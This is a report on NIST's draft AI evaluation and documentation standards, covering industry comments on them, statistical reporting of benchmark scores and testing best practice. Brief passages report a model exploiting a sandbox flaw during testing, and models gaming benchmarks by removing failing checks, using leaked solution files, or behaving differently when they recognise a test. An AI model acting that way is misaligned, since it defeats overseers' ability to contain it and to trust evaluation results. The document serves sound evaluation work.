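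A large model's behavior depends on billions of trained parameters, and nobody has formally defined, for example, a harmless answer to a medical question. Better tools for writing proofs may eventually help with the model's size, but they don't supply the missing definition, so NIST's statement still holds. Proofs could nonetheless make AI systems safer by covering the conventional code around a model, such as the sandbox that confines an agent during a test. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in one such sandbox.

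Without a proof, evaluators have to rely on samples, and their findings are mostly probabilities. NIST warns that the people who receive these results must not mistake them for certainties. The sample also has to represent the cases that matter, which becomes harder as systems grow more complicated. A product with ten on/off settings has 1,024 configurations, and users can type many different questions into each one, so no organization has time to test everything.

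Results also go out of date, because an AI system's surroundings change and some systems continue to learn after release. For example, Opus 5.5 answered many more of SecureBio's benign and borderline biology questions after only a week. NIST suggests that some evaluation plans should include continuous checks or regular repeats.

Engineers often test a complicated product by testing its parts and then the connections between them. NIST considers this difficult for many AI systems. A model can behave unpredictably and affect the components built on top of it, the components may influence one another in several directions, and people may use the finished system differently than the evaluators did. A buyer therefore can't validate a product by collecting good results for each of its components. Arnold and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018.

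NIST says TEVV may never fully settle some heavily debated matters, including some questions of ethical behavior. For objectives that can be measured, but only with difficulty, it recommends using methods from psychology and other social sciences, such as interviews and surveys, and accepting that these methods are usually less precise.

### What industry groups asked NIST to change

NIST invited comments on the outline until September 12, 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit with support from AI companies, argued that general-purpose AI needs separate guidance because nobody can fully list its abilities and risks in advance. By contrast, the Forum said, a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so writing requirements for it is fairly easy.

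This is a problem for verification as well as validation, because a developer can verify only the requirements that somebody has thought to write down. NIST acknowledges in its outline that objectives for AI systems with high-level tasks are hard to measure, but the outline offers little help to a developer who doesn't yet know what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that NIST draw on the Forum's own technical reports, which document practices that its member companies helped develop. These reports would be useful, but if NIST relied on them too much, the standard would mostly consist of practices that leading developers already follow.

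The Forum also complained that NIST hadn't defined the difference between a model and a system. This criticism is fair, since NIST's own security example depends on that difference, and a definition would be easy to add.

Its request for guidance on marginal risk is harder to judge. Marginal risk is the extra danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including ones that don't use AI. The comparison is sensible for a model that repeats information found in any library. But if the alternatives include competitors' latest models, each new release may add only a little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Evaluators who use this approach should at least state what they are comparing the model with.

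Hugging Face (2025) objected that evaluation is broader than TEVV. It wanted NIST to treat TEVV as one approach alongside benchmarking, safety evaluations, measurement of underlying abilities, open-ended exploration and studies of real-world impact. Much of this disagreement is about wording, since NIST's definition of evaluation allows both qualitative and quantitative methods and so covers most of these approaches. Open-ended exploration fits less well because the definition requires criteria, and people who probe a model for unexpected behavior can't write criteria for behavior they haven't imagined.

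Hugging Face also wanted the main text to treat contamination as a threat to validity. Contamination occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data, so that a high score may partly reflect memorization. NIST planned to cover it only in the appendices, but the main text seems the better place because contamination can completely invalidate a result. The company also proposed presenting TEVV results in existing formats such as model cards, instead of in a separate set of documents. This would save developers work, and readers would find the results next to the model they describe.

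The US Chamber of Commerce (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*) and TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, both asked NIST to move red teaming from an appendix into the main text and to add "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together to fix what the attackers find. Both also asked for more on agents, monitoring after release, the origin of models and a scale for the severity of flaws. Their letters overlap so much that they shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

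NIST can reply that it put nearly all methods in an appendix, not just red teaming, because they are changing too fast to standardize. But TechNet distinguishes assurance, which confirms that a system meets its stated requirements, from a search for unknown flaws. This is a good reason for some change, because an organization that only verifies its system may never look for unknown flaws. NIST could describe this kind of search in the main text and leave the techniques in the appendix.

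TechNet is less convincing on monitoring. It writes that the outline doesn't explicitly recommend continuous monitoring after deployment, but NIST does mention continuous evaluation and regular re-evaluation as things a plan may need. TechNet also hopes for a process that "certifies a model remains safe", which is more than NIST thinks evaluation can do.

TechNet also proposed a library of standard metrics, so that words such as "robust" and "fair" would mean the same thing across companies. Shared metrics would make system cards easier to compare, but they would not replace validation. In the invented example, the supplier and the agency both measured the share of claims sorted correctly, but they got very different results because their test cases differed. A severity scale has a similar weakness, because the harm from a flaw depends on where people use the system.

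### Whether a full draft has followed

No full draft of the TEVV standard appears to have come out by early December 2026. NIST released the outline on July 29, 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). On July 30, 2026, NIST's project page still listed only a "draft outline" for TEVV. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes a different text, on public documentation, as the project's first release. Slides by Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group for AI standards and guidelines, describe the agency as working on concrete text from the outlines and the feedback (*AI Standards Zero Drafts*).

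NIST has meanwhile published other drafts on measurement. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces one that gives guidance on benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another, on uplift, the extent to which AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The second announcement uses "SI" for what used to be called AI, and "CAISSI" as the new name of CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models.

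The new names follow an executive order from September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The change is incomplete. NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title.

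NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced on August 7, is the draft closest to the outline. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own objectives. The resulting assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", is a series of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The framework is closer to a working procedure than the outline is, but it is separate from the promised standard.

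NIST asked for comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft by October 6, 2026, and its first question was about the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The agency was still consulting on these basic terms more than a year after the outline. Until it settles them, a developer that describes a model as "validated" should state for which use and against which requirements.

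## What would NIST's draft standard put in public documentation?

NIST has made more progress on its other zero draft, which concerns what developers publish about their models and datasets. In July 2026, it released a full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The text contains advice on writing documentation, a template for models and a template for datasets. A developer can satisfy the basic model template by identifying the model. Most of the detail is in a stricter layer called a profile. The text does not cover the filters and other safeguards around a model.

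### From NIST's draft to an international standard

NIST announced the Zero Drafts project in March 2025. According to Dunietz, people who work with AI standards kept telling the agency that they needed some standards urgently and that a much wider range of experts should help write them. These needs conflict because committees take longer when more people have to agree. NIST therefore gathers comments first, publishes an outline and then a draft, and gives the standards committee a nearly finished text. The outline for this draft standard, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), was open for comments until October 17, 2025.

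NIST plans to submit the final version to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector. INCITS/AI represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the international standards organizations ISO and IEC run jointly. INCITS/AI would have to propose the document as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. SC 42's members would then negotiate the text by consensus and could change any part of it. NIST expects to contribute heavily but to be "just one voice among many", and it doesn't plan to maintain the document afterwards.

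The draft already uses ISO and IEC's vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Since the standard would be voluntary, even a "shall" would bind only developers that claim their document conforms. Such a developer can ignore a "should" and still make that claim truthfully, but it has to meet every "shall". Other developers can disregard the standard, though the law may still require them to document their models.

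### Eight fields, one of them required

A field is one defined entry in a document. The model template has eight main fields, which NIST calls root fields. The last column of the table shows their status in the default profile, a stricter version of the template that NIST supplies with it.

| Root field | What it covers | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version or other details that show which model the document describes | Required | Required |
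| Intended use | The applications the developer had in mind, and perhaps unsuitable ones | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | The terms for using, sharing and modifying the model | Optional | Required if outsiders get access under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Architecture, expected inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | The training procedure and data | Optional | Recommended |
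| Evaluation | Evidence of the model's quality and fitness for use, including risk analyses | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Who updates, monitors and eventually retires the model, and how | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | The policies and practices the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

In the 2025 outline, NIST wrote that all fields, including evaluation, "should be provided". In the 2026 draft, it turned this recommendation into a requirement for identification but loosened it for six of the other seven fields. NIST explains that the basic template has to work for every kind of model, organization and country. Businesses had also asked for more freedom, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which wanted "less prescriptive language". NIST doesn't attribute the change to any particular comment.

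Under NIST's basic template, a developer could publish a conforming document without including test results, which were the core of the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

NIST is stricter about where information goes. If a document includes information that matches a field, it must include that field, and the field must contain the information or refer to it. A field can't include material that doesn't belong there. For example, a developer can't put its test results only under a heading such as "Safety highlights", because the document also needs an evaluation field that contains or refers to them. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which spreads test results over most of its parts, could meet this rule by adding a short field of cross-references.

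This makes documents easier to compare and to search by computer. NIST recommends publishing a machine-readable version as well as one for people, so that a hospital, for instance, could search a large collection for models intended for medical images. The rule also makes gaps easier to spot. If a conforming document has no evaluation field, the reader knows it contains no evaluation evidence, but the developer may have published some elsewhere, such as in a blog post or separate risk report.

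### What the default profile adds

A profile adapts a template to a particular setting, such as an industry, a type of model, a level of risk or a region with its own rules. Anyone can write one. A profile can add fields, divide existing ones into subfields and set conditions for when they apply. It can also raise a root field from optional to recommended or required, but it can't lower one. For example, NIST says a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy field, while one for astronomical images would probably leave it optional.

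A developer that claims conformity must state whether it conforms to the basic template or a specific profile. Readers should check which one applies, because the two can differ greatly.

The default profile is meant to suit many settings. Besides raising the root fields as shown in the table, it requires a short description of the model and a version number for the document itself. The version number is useful when a developer corrects a document without changing the model, as Anthropic did with the card for Fable 5. Other requirements apply only in certain cases. For example, a developer must give the model's retirement date if it has set one.

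Suppose an invented company called Marlow sells access to a language model called Heron 2.1 and wants to publish as little as possible.

| Entry | What Marlow writes | Which version requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Heron 2.1, released by Marlow on May 4, 2026 | Basic template and default profile |
| Description | A language model that reads and writes text | Default profile |
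| Document version | 1.0 | Default profile |
| License | A link to Marlow's terms of service, including its list of banned uses | Default profile, because customers get access under these terms |

The first row satisfies the basic template if it distinguishes this model from any other. All four rows together satisfy the default profile if Marlow has no retirement date to announce and its terms don't require users to credit the company. The document would still omit the model's intended use, training data and test results.

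Marlow would have to write much more if it also followed the recommendations. It would describe the tasks it designed Heron for and any limitations that users might not expect. It would list each training dataset and the stage of training that used it. It would explain its evaluation methods, say which tests were automated and which needed people, and give the results. It would also describe how it monitors Heron and say who checked the document for accuracy.

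A customer would find this second document far more useful than the four-row one, yet Marlow could make the same claim of conformity for either. A customer with enough bargaining power could insist on the recommended fields, and Amironesei and Dunietz point out that a certification scheme can treat a profile's recommendations as requirements. Unless a customer or scheme requires those fields, a reader can learn from the claim mainly how Marlow arranged the information, not how much of it there is.

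Even the default profile makes some important evidence optional, including third-party evaluation, results broken down by group, and measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals. NIST writes that information about uncertainty helps readers judge whether performance claims "are stable enough to support deployment decisions", which is a good argument for recommending it.

One reason to leave third-party evaluation optional is that many small developers have never had any. But NIST could recommend that developers describe outside tests if any took place, and give the uncertainty whenever they publish a score. The default profile already contains conditional recommendations. For instance, it recommends incident reports only if the model was in use before the document came out.

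The draft's rules on risk are also stricter for datasets than for models. If people have publicly documented harm and traced it to a dataset or a similar one, the default dataset profile requires a risk analysis. The model profile only recommends one in the same situation. NIST doesn't explain the difference, and it is hard to see why the rule should be weaker for models, which people use more directly. The condition also depends on past harm, so the risk analysis is optional for a new kind of model with no record of harm.

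The dataset profile is stricter in other ways too. It requires information on what a dataset contains and how its makers built it, and evidence that the data suit any task they intended. But a company that describes a dataset only as part of a model's documentation may relax these requirements if it can't get or reveal the information. A publisher of a standalone dataset could therefore face more demands than a company that trains a commercial model on the same data.

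### Who decides what to leave out

NIST wants documents to be correct, easy to understand, informative, up to date, and easy to find and maintain. They should follow the usual conventions so that people can compare them. They should also be "judicious", meaning that they include only relevant information suitable for the public and leave out anything private, proprietary or unlawful to disclose.

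Being informative and being judicious often conflict. In NIST's example, a potential user of a model that processes personal information would want to know a lot about its training data, but the details might expose the people in that data. Detailed test results can also help attackers as well as buyers. In these cases, the developer has to weigh the interests of different outsiders.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because the developer who benefits from the secrecy also decides what to publish. NIST advises organizations to settle the trade-offs "based on their context and organizational objectives". It also avoids calling most outcomes good or bad. For example, it notes that documentation can help others build on a model, which a provider may or may not want.

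This is a realistic account of how companies decide what to publish, but it gives a reader little basis for arguing that a company left out too much. NIST could at least ask developers to mark what they have withheld and explain why. Readers could then distinguish deliberate omissions from oversights without developers having to disclose the withheld information.

Industry groups were more worried about disclosing too much. BSA, a business software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for separate tiers of information in its *Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Extended Outline* (2025). Regulators might see the most, companies that build on a model would get the technical details they need, and the public would get a plain-language overview.

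BSA also complained that the outline "necessarily requires the disclosure of sensitive proprietary information". This was an exaggeration, since the fields were recommendations. NIST let organizations choose "any subset" of the suggested details for each field and told them to omit proprietary information.

Researchers, journalists and small businesses could use a description of how a company cleaned and labeled its data, although BSA is right that it means little to most people. These groups may not be able to get the details under a confidentiality agreement, and with only a plain overview they would have to accept many of the company's claims without checking them.

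The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to drop the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for training). The 2026 draft keeps all three, but only as optional details. This seems a sensible compromise, because companies can withhold the information, and those that want to publish it know where to put it.

Detail also conflicts with readability. Longer documents overwhelm some readers and take more work to keep current, which is a problem for a company that releases a new model every few weeks. NIST suggests publishing different versions for different audiences, or letting readers open the details only when they want them. But several versions take more work to maintain and may come to contradict one another.

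NIST also advises developers to start writing documentation early, choose somebody to coordinate, have the specialists describe their own parts and ask readers what they need. The process can have effects even if nobody publishes the result. A team that gathers information about a sensitive dataset may realize that it needs to remove more identifying details. But collecting everything in one place may also allow staff to identify people in the data without permission.

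### The safeguards around the model

NIST defines an AI model as only its architecture and parameters, which leaves out a chatbot's filters, standing instructions and tools.

In the invented example, Marlow might run Heron behind a filter that blocks instructions for making explosives, while a reseller offers it without the filter. Both products contain the same model, so a single model document could describe both correctly. But it would not tell a school choosing between them that only Marlow's version has the filter, which is the difference that matters most.

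Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model by NIST's definition, and the template does not cover the restrictions that separate them. Nor does it cover later changes to the system around a model. When Opus 5.5 began to answer many more of SecureBio's biology questions after release, apparently because Anthropic had changed that system, a document about the model alone would not have needed an update.

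NIST originally considered including systems, and its project page still lists the topic as documentation about "system and data characteristics", although the scope below mentions only models and datasets. In the outline, NIST acknowledged "substantial interest" in documenting whole systems but decided that too few people had studied or tried it. A system document would also have to cover how several models interact and what different products are for.

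In the 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz add a practical argument. They found no principled way to include some components, such as filters, without having to document entire systems.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, objected to the exclusion when it commented on the outline. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* summarizes its letter. CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and said its analysis had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. It wanted NIST to acknowledge that such documentation is important and make clear that it would be a focus of future work.

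CDT is right that there are proposals to build on. IBM's FactSheets covered complete services in 2018, and Meta tried out system cards in 2022. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) cites another 2022 system card proposal, by Gursoy and Kakadiaris, which covers the training data, the model's architecture and the setting in which people use the system.

There is less evidence that these proposals work. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for CDT but only 21 empirical studies of their use. They describe the effects of documentation on governance as underexplored. Their remark partly supports NIST's caution, but it also applies to documentation of data and models, which NIST is willing to standardize.

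NIST's better argument is that it would have few established documentation practices to write down. *Blueprints of Trust* favors system cards, but reports that most existing ones concentrate on the model and omit the controls around it, such as login checks, activity logs and limits on how often people can use the system. However, companies may omit these partly because no standard requires them.

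NIST is also right that the boundary is hard to draw, as its template shows. The default profile mentions classifiers as one way to monitor a model's performance, so a classifier that flags bad answers for the developer would fit under maintenance and monitoring. The same program could also be used to block those answers, but it would then be outside the scope.

The most serious problem is that a reader may not know whether a test result describes the bare model or the finished product. NIST could fix this without drawing a perfect boundary between the two by asking developers to list the filters and tools that were active during each test. The list would take a line or two and wouldn't require a description of the whole system. The default profile suggests giving the access conditions for third-party tests, but no evaluation field explicitly covers which safeguards were on.

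Despite the exclusion, developers can describe their safeguards by adding their own root fields, and a profile can also add fields. An industry group could, for example, write a profile for chatbots with a field for output filters. Amironesei and Dunietz say that much of the guidance would still apply to documents that include such components, though it would probably need some adaptation. Comparison is a major purpose of a standard, but readers will have trouble comparing the safeguards of different products until many developers adopt the same profile.

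NIST has partly met CDT's request by leaving system documentation to "future work", but it has made no firm plan. One topic it did not choose for the pilot would have produced common descriptions of the components of AI systems and how they relate. Those descriptions would be a natural first step toward documenting AI systems, and NIST says it may return to the topic if it extends the project.

The draft addresses some of CDT's smaller points. CDT had asked NIST to distinguish datasets for different stages of training, and the default profile now has a subfield for this. It had also complained that governance got too little attention, and governance is now the only field that the basic model template recommends. But CDT also wanted developers to disclose whether the training and test data overlap, since this can distort the results, and no field covers this.

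### Comments and the next version

NIST asked for comments on the 2026 draft by September 16, 2026, and wanted reviewers to disclose any help from AI assistants. By early December it had apparently published neither the comments nor a revised draft. The objections from BSA, the Chamber of Commerce and CDT all concern the 2025 outline, so they don't show what these groups think of the 2026 draft's looser requirements.

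NIST describes the next version as "possibly final", but the introduction and bibliography are still blank. NIST is considering adding a machine-readable example and an explanation of how the text relates to other ISO and IEC standards. Reviewers had also asked for concrete examples of what to write in each field, which would help a lot because two developers could read a phrase such as "technical assumptions" quite differently. ANSI notes that NIST may still use late comments in later work on the standard.

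If SC 42 adopts the text, somebody will have to keep it current. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, propose automating part of this work. They downloaded nearly 1.6 million documentation files from Hugging Face and developed software to compare the files' headings and vocabulary with the templates in NIST's outline. Words that are common in the files but missing from the templates could indicate possible updates.

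This could help NIST's successors notice new techniques and terms quickly. It is a poor way to decide what developers should disclose, because Bajcsy and Keyrouz use "best practices" to mean common ones. If most developers leave out confidence intervals, a template based on common practice will omit them too.

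## How should a test result be reported so that a reader can judge it?

A test score means little unless the report explains how the tester got it and how much it could have varied by chance. Suppose Marlow, the invented company that sells the language model Heron 2.1, states in its documentation that Heron scored 80% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. Even if this is true, a reader can't judge from it whether the model is dangerous, or even whether it is better than the previous one.

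Marlow hasn't said which version it tested. Developers sometimes test an early version, or one without safeguards, and then sell a different one. If the tested version refused some questions, the score partly measures its refusals. Marlow also hasn't described the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. A tester who asks each question once in plain words may get a much lower score than one who lets the model reason at length and look things up.

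The reader also needs to know how the test was scored. If each question has four possible answers, guessing alone gives about 25%. Written answers rule out most lucky guesses but need a grader, who may be lenient or strict. The reader needs a human baseline too, which is the score of people who took the same test. A score of 80% would be worrying if virologists average 40%, but unremarkable if students average 85%. Marlow should also say what score would have changed its conclusion, because if it would have called Heron safe at both 60% and 95%, the test played no part in the decision.

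The number of questions is missing too, and without it nobody can work out how precise the 80% is.

### How much a score can vary by chance

Suppose the test had 200 questions and Heron got 160 right, or 80%. The standard error, which is how far a score typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Heron's score, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If testers drew many new sets of 200 similar questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on such questions.

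Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, in this case 800. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five about the same experiment, a model may get all five wrong for the same reason, so the real uncertainty is larger. The interval also doesn't account for errors in the answer key or for questions that leaked into the training data.

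Suppose Heron 2.0, the previous version, scored 75% on the same 200 questions. If Marlow treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, and the interval for the 5-point improvement runs from about −3 to 13, so the new version might be no better. But the scores are probably related, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. Marlow should therefore compare the two versions question by question.

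| | Heron 2.0 right | Heron 2.0 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2.1 right | 146 | 14 |
| Heron 2.1 wrong | 4 | 36 |

The two versions got the same result on 182 questions, so the comparison depends on the other 18. The new version got 14 of these right and the old one got the other 4. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 would be like a coin toss, and a fair coin splits 18 tosses at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time. The interval for the improvement narrows to about 1 to 9 points.

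The scores would also be 80% and 75% if the two versions had disagreed on many more questions. If only the new version had been right on 40 questions and only the old one on 30, the interval would again run from about −3 to 13. A reader can't tell from the two percentages which case applies, so Marlow would have to publish the result for each question, or at least the four counts in the table. Publishing this data would be especially useful in system cards like Anthropic's, which often compare a model with its predecessor.

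### Accuracy on a benchmark and on questions like it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions of the same kind.

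The interval from 74.5% to 85.5% applies to Heron's generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and the result varies only because the model may answer the same question differently on another run. Suppose Heron always gets 150 of the 200 questions right, always gets 30 wrong and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, and a single run will usually land within about 2 points of that. Averaging five runs narrows the margin to about 1 point. Rerunning the test cannot bring the margin for generalized accuracy below about 5 points, however many times it is done, because there are still only 200 questions.

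Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. A company whose model tops a leaderboard by a small margin can truthfully say that the model did best on that benchmark. But a buyer usually wants to know whether it would also do best on other questions, and the same data may not show this.

Keller and colleagues demonstrate a method that is established in other fields but uncommon in AI, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates the abilities of the AI models and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version:

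log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is its ability and d is the difficulty of the question. The left side, called the log-odds, is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 has about an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1.4 and a 94% chance at difficulty −1.4. The method is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed quantities and difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. This lets evaluators estimate how an AI model would do on questions outside the benchmark.

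Keller and colleagues tried the method on results from 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. It gave much the same accuracy figures as a plain average, often with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

The difficulty estimates are useful for inspecting a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned. Models and people may struggle with different questions, or the labels may be poor.

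The method also separates two kinds of failure that can produce the same average score. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a set of models averaged about 83% on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their results were fairly consistent across runs of the same question but varied more between questions. On the logic problems, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

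Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. In the invented benefits agency example, the assistant sorted 962 of 1,000 agreed claims correctly, for an interval of about 95.0% to 97.4%. Its accuracy on the agency's own mail was 81%, far below that interval, because the mail contained many more handwritten letters than the test claims did.

### What NIST's draft practices cover

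NIST released a draft of broader guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), on January 30, 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems, and drew on its experience of evaluating models with leading American developers. The comment period closed on March 31. As of early December, NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version.

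The draft follows the steps of an evaluation in order. Evaluators define an objective and choose a suitable benchmark, considering whether models may have trained on its questions. They then design the procedure, record the settings, run the test and look for bugs. Finally, they analyze and report the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers who study AI agents, discusses each of these practices. Under the draft, evaluators should quantify the uncertainty that comes from randomness in a model's answers and from the choice of questions. They should also qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each question as well as averages, which would allow the comparison in the table above. The draft describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice.

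The Princeton researchers approve of this structure but object that the draft concentrates on capability, which evaluators usually measure as average accuracy. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of completing any task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only about 17% of the time. Suppose another agent always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 70%, but a company can avoid giving the second agent the tasks it fails, while the first may fail at any task.

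The researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective with four aspects. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robust if it copes with changed conditions. It is predictable if it can recognize when it is likely to fail. Safety concerns how much harm its failures do, which an average doesn't show because it counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures.

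The evidence comes from 14 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The agents often coped well with technical faults, such as an unresponsive server, but failed when somebody reworded an instruction.

Princeton University calls these findings preliminary, and the newest models in the study are about a year old, so the gap may have changed since. The argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on the gap's size. NIST's draft discusses the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want repetition to be a basic requirement. Five runs cost little for a multiple-choice test but a lot for an agent that works on one task for hours. A sensible minimum would be for every report to state the number of runs and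 how much the results varied between them.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups argue that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if nobody thought to look for them. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a trial in which NFHA checked for racial steering when language models recommended homes to potential buyers. According to the letter, current benchmarks don't detect this kind of discrimination.

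The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to check for disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to identical requests from people of, for example, different races. They also want checks for disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. Reports would break results down by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics.

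This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted from model cards in 2018, and automated tests can do part of it well. An evaluator can send a model the same housing request hundreds of times, change only the buyer's apparent race and compare the answers. Disparate impact is harder to test because it also depends on who uses a product and how. Reporting scores by group also requires many more test cases. If an evaluator splits 200 cases evenly among eight groups, each group has only 25, and the 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% extends about 16 points either way.

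The letter gives no figures from the housing trial, so it is stronger as an argument about what to measure than as evidence of how models behave. It is also useful as a warning about automatic grading, because NFHA found invented content and faulty prompts only when people checked the raw output. The letter adds that a company may withdraw the model that does the grading, which would break the evaluation.

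### How testers can get a fair score

Government institutes that test AI have since published joint guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice*, released in July 2026, builds on NIST's draft and is meant for testers outside the companies. It is the network's first such document, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

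Its most useful advice is about elicitation, which means trying many prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. If testers do this on the questions they use for the final score, they may settle on a prompt that happens to suit those questions, and the score will be too high. The network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests studying two to five questions by hand, adjusting the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the rest, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score.

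This split prevents an inflated score but makes the result less precise. Of 200 questions, only 40 to 60 would be left for the final score, and the interval around a score of 80% would extend 10 to 12 points either way instead of 5.5. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. If the benchmark is small, it might be better for testers to adjust their prompts on similar questions from elsewhere.

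Testers should always grade answers in the same way, but whether they should give every model the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that works badly for one model gives a poor idea of what that model could do, so a test of maximum ability may need a different prompt for each model. In that case, the report should describe what the testers tried and why they chose the final version.

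Testers should also record how much reasoning they allowed the model, whether safeguards were on and which company hosted it. The host matters because some providers run a model in a compressed form or limit how much text it can take in at once, which can reduce its abilities.

Testers also choose how to combine repeated attempts at a task. If the agent with a 70% chance of success makes five attempts, it scores 70% when testers average the results, 99.8% when one success is enough, and 17% when all five must succeed. The 99.8% is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 17% to a company that needs the same task done correctly every day. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which method the testers used.

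Some high scores are misleading because models have searched for a benchmark's answers online, removed checks that their code was failing, or used solution files left in the test environment. The network therefore wants testers to keep complete logs and read some of the transcripts, using other models to help search the rest. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Testers should report any comments suggesting that a model recognized the test, though a model may have done so without commenting on it.

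### A checklist for dangerous capabilities

The network's guidance does not cover interpreting the results, but *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), does. The standard is for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and it has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
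|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test concerns, the scores that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, an example question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers and how consistently |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards that were on, the prompting and other techniques |
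| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the testers got them, or the reason for having none and another comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and what would have disproved it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpretation before release, notable disagreements |

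A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for satisfying it partially and 0 otherwise. On one criterion, for example, it gets half a point for saying whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For the full point, it must normally also give the relevant range of scores, justify it briefly, and say whether the developer chose it before or after the test. A developer that picks a threshold after seeing the score can pick one that the model doesn't reach.

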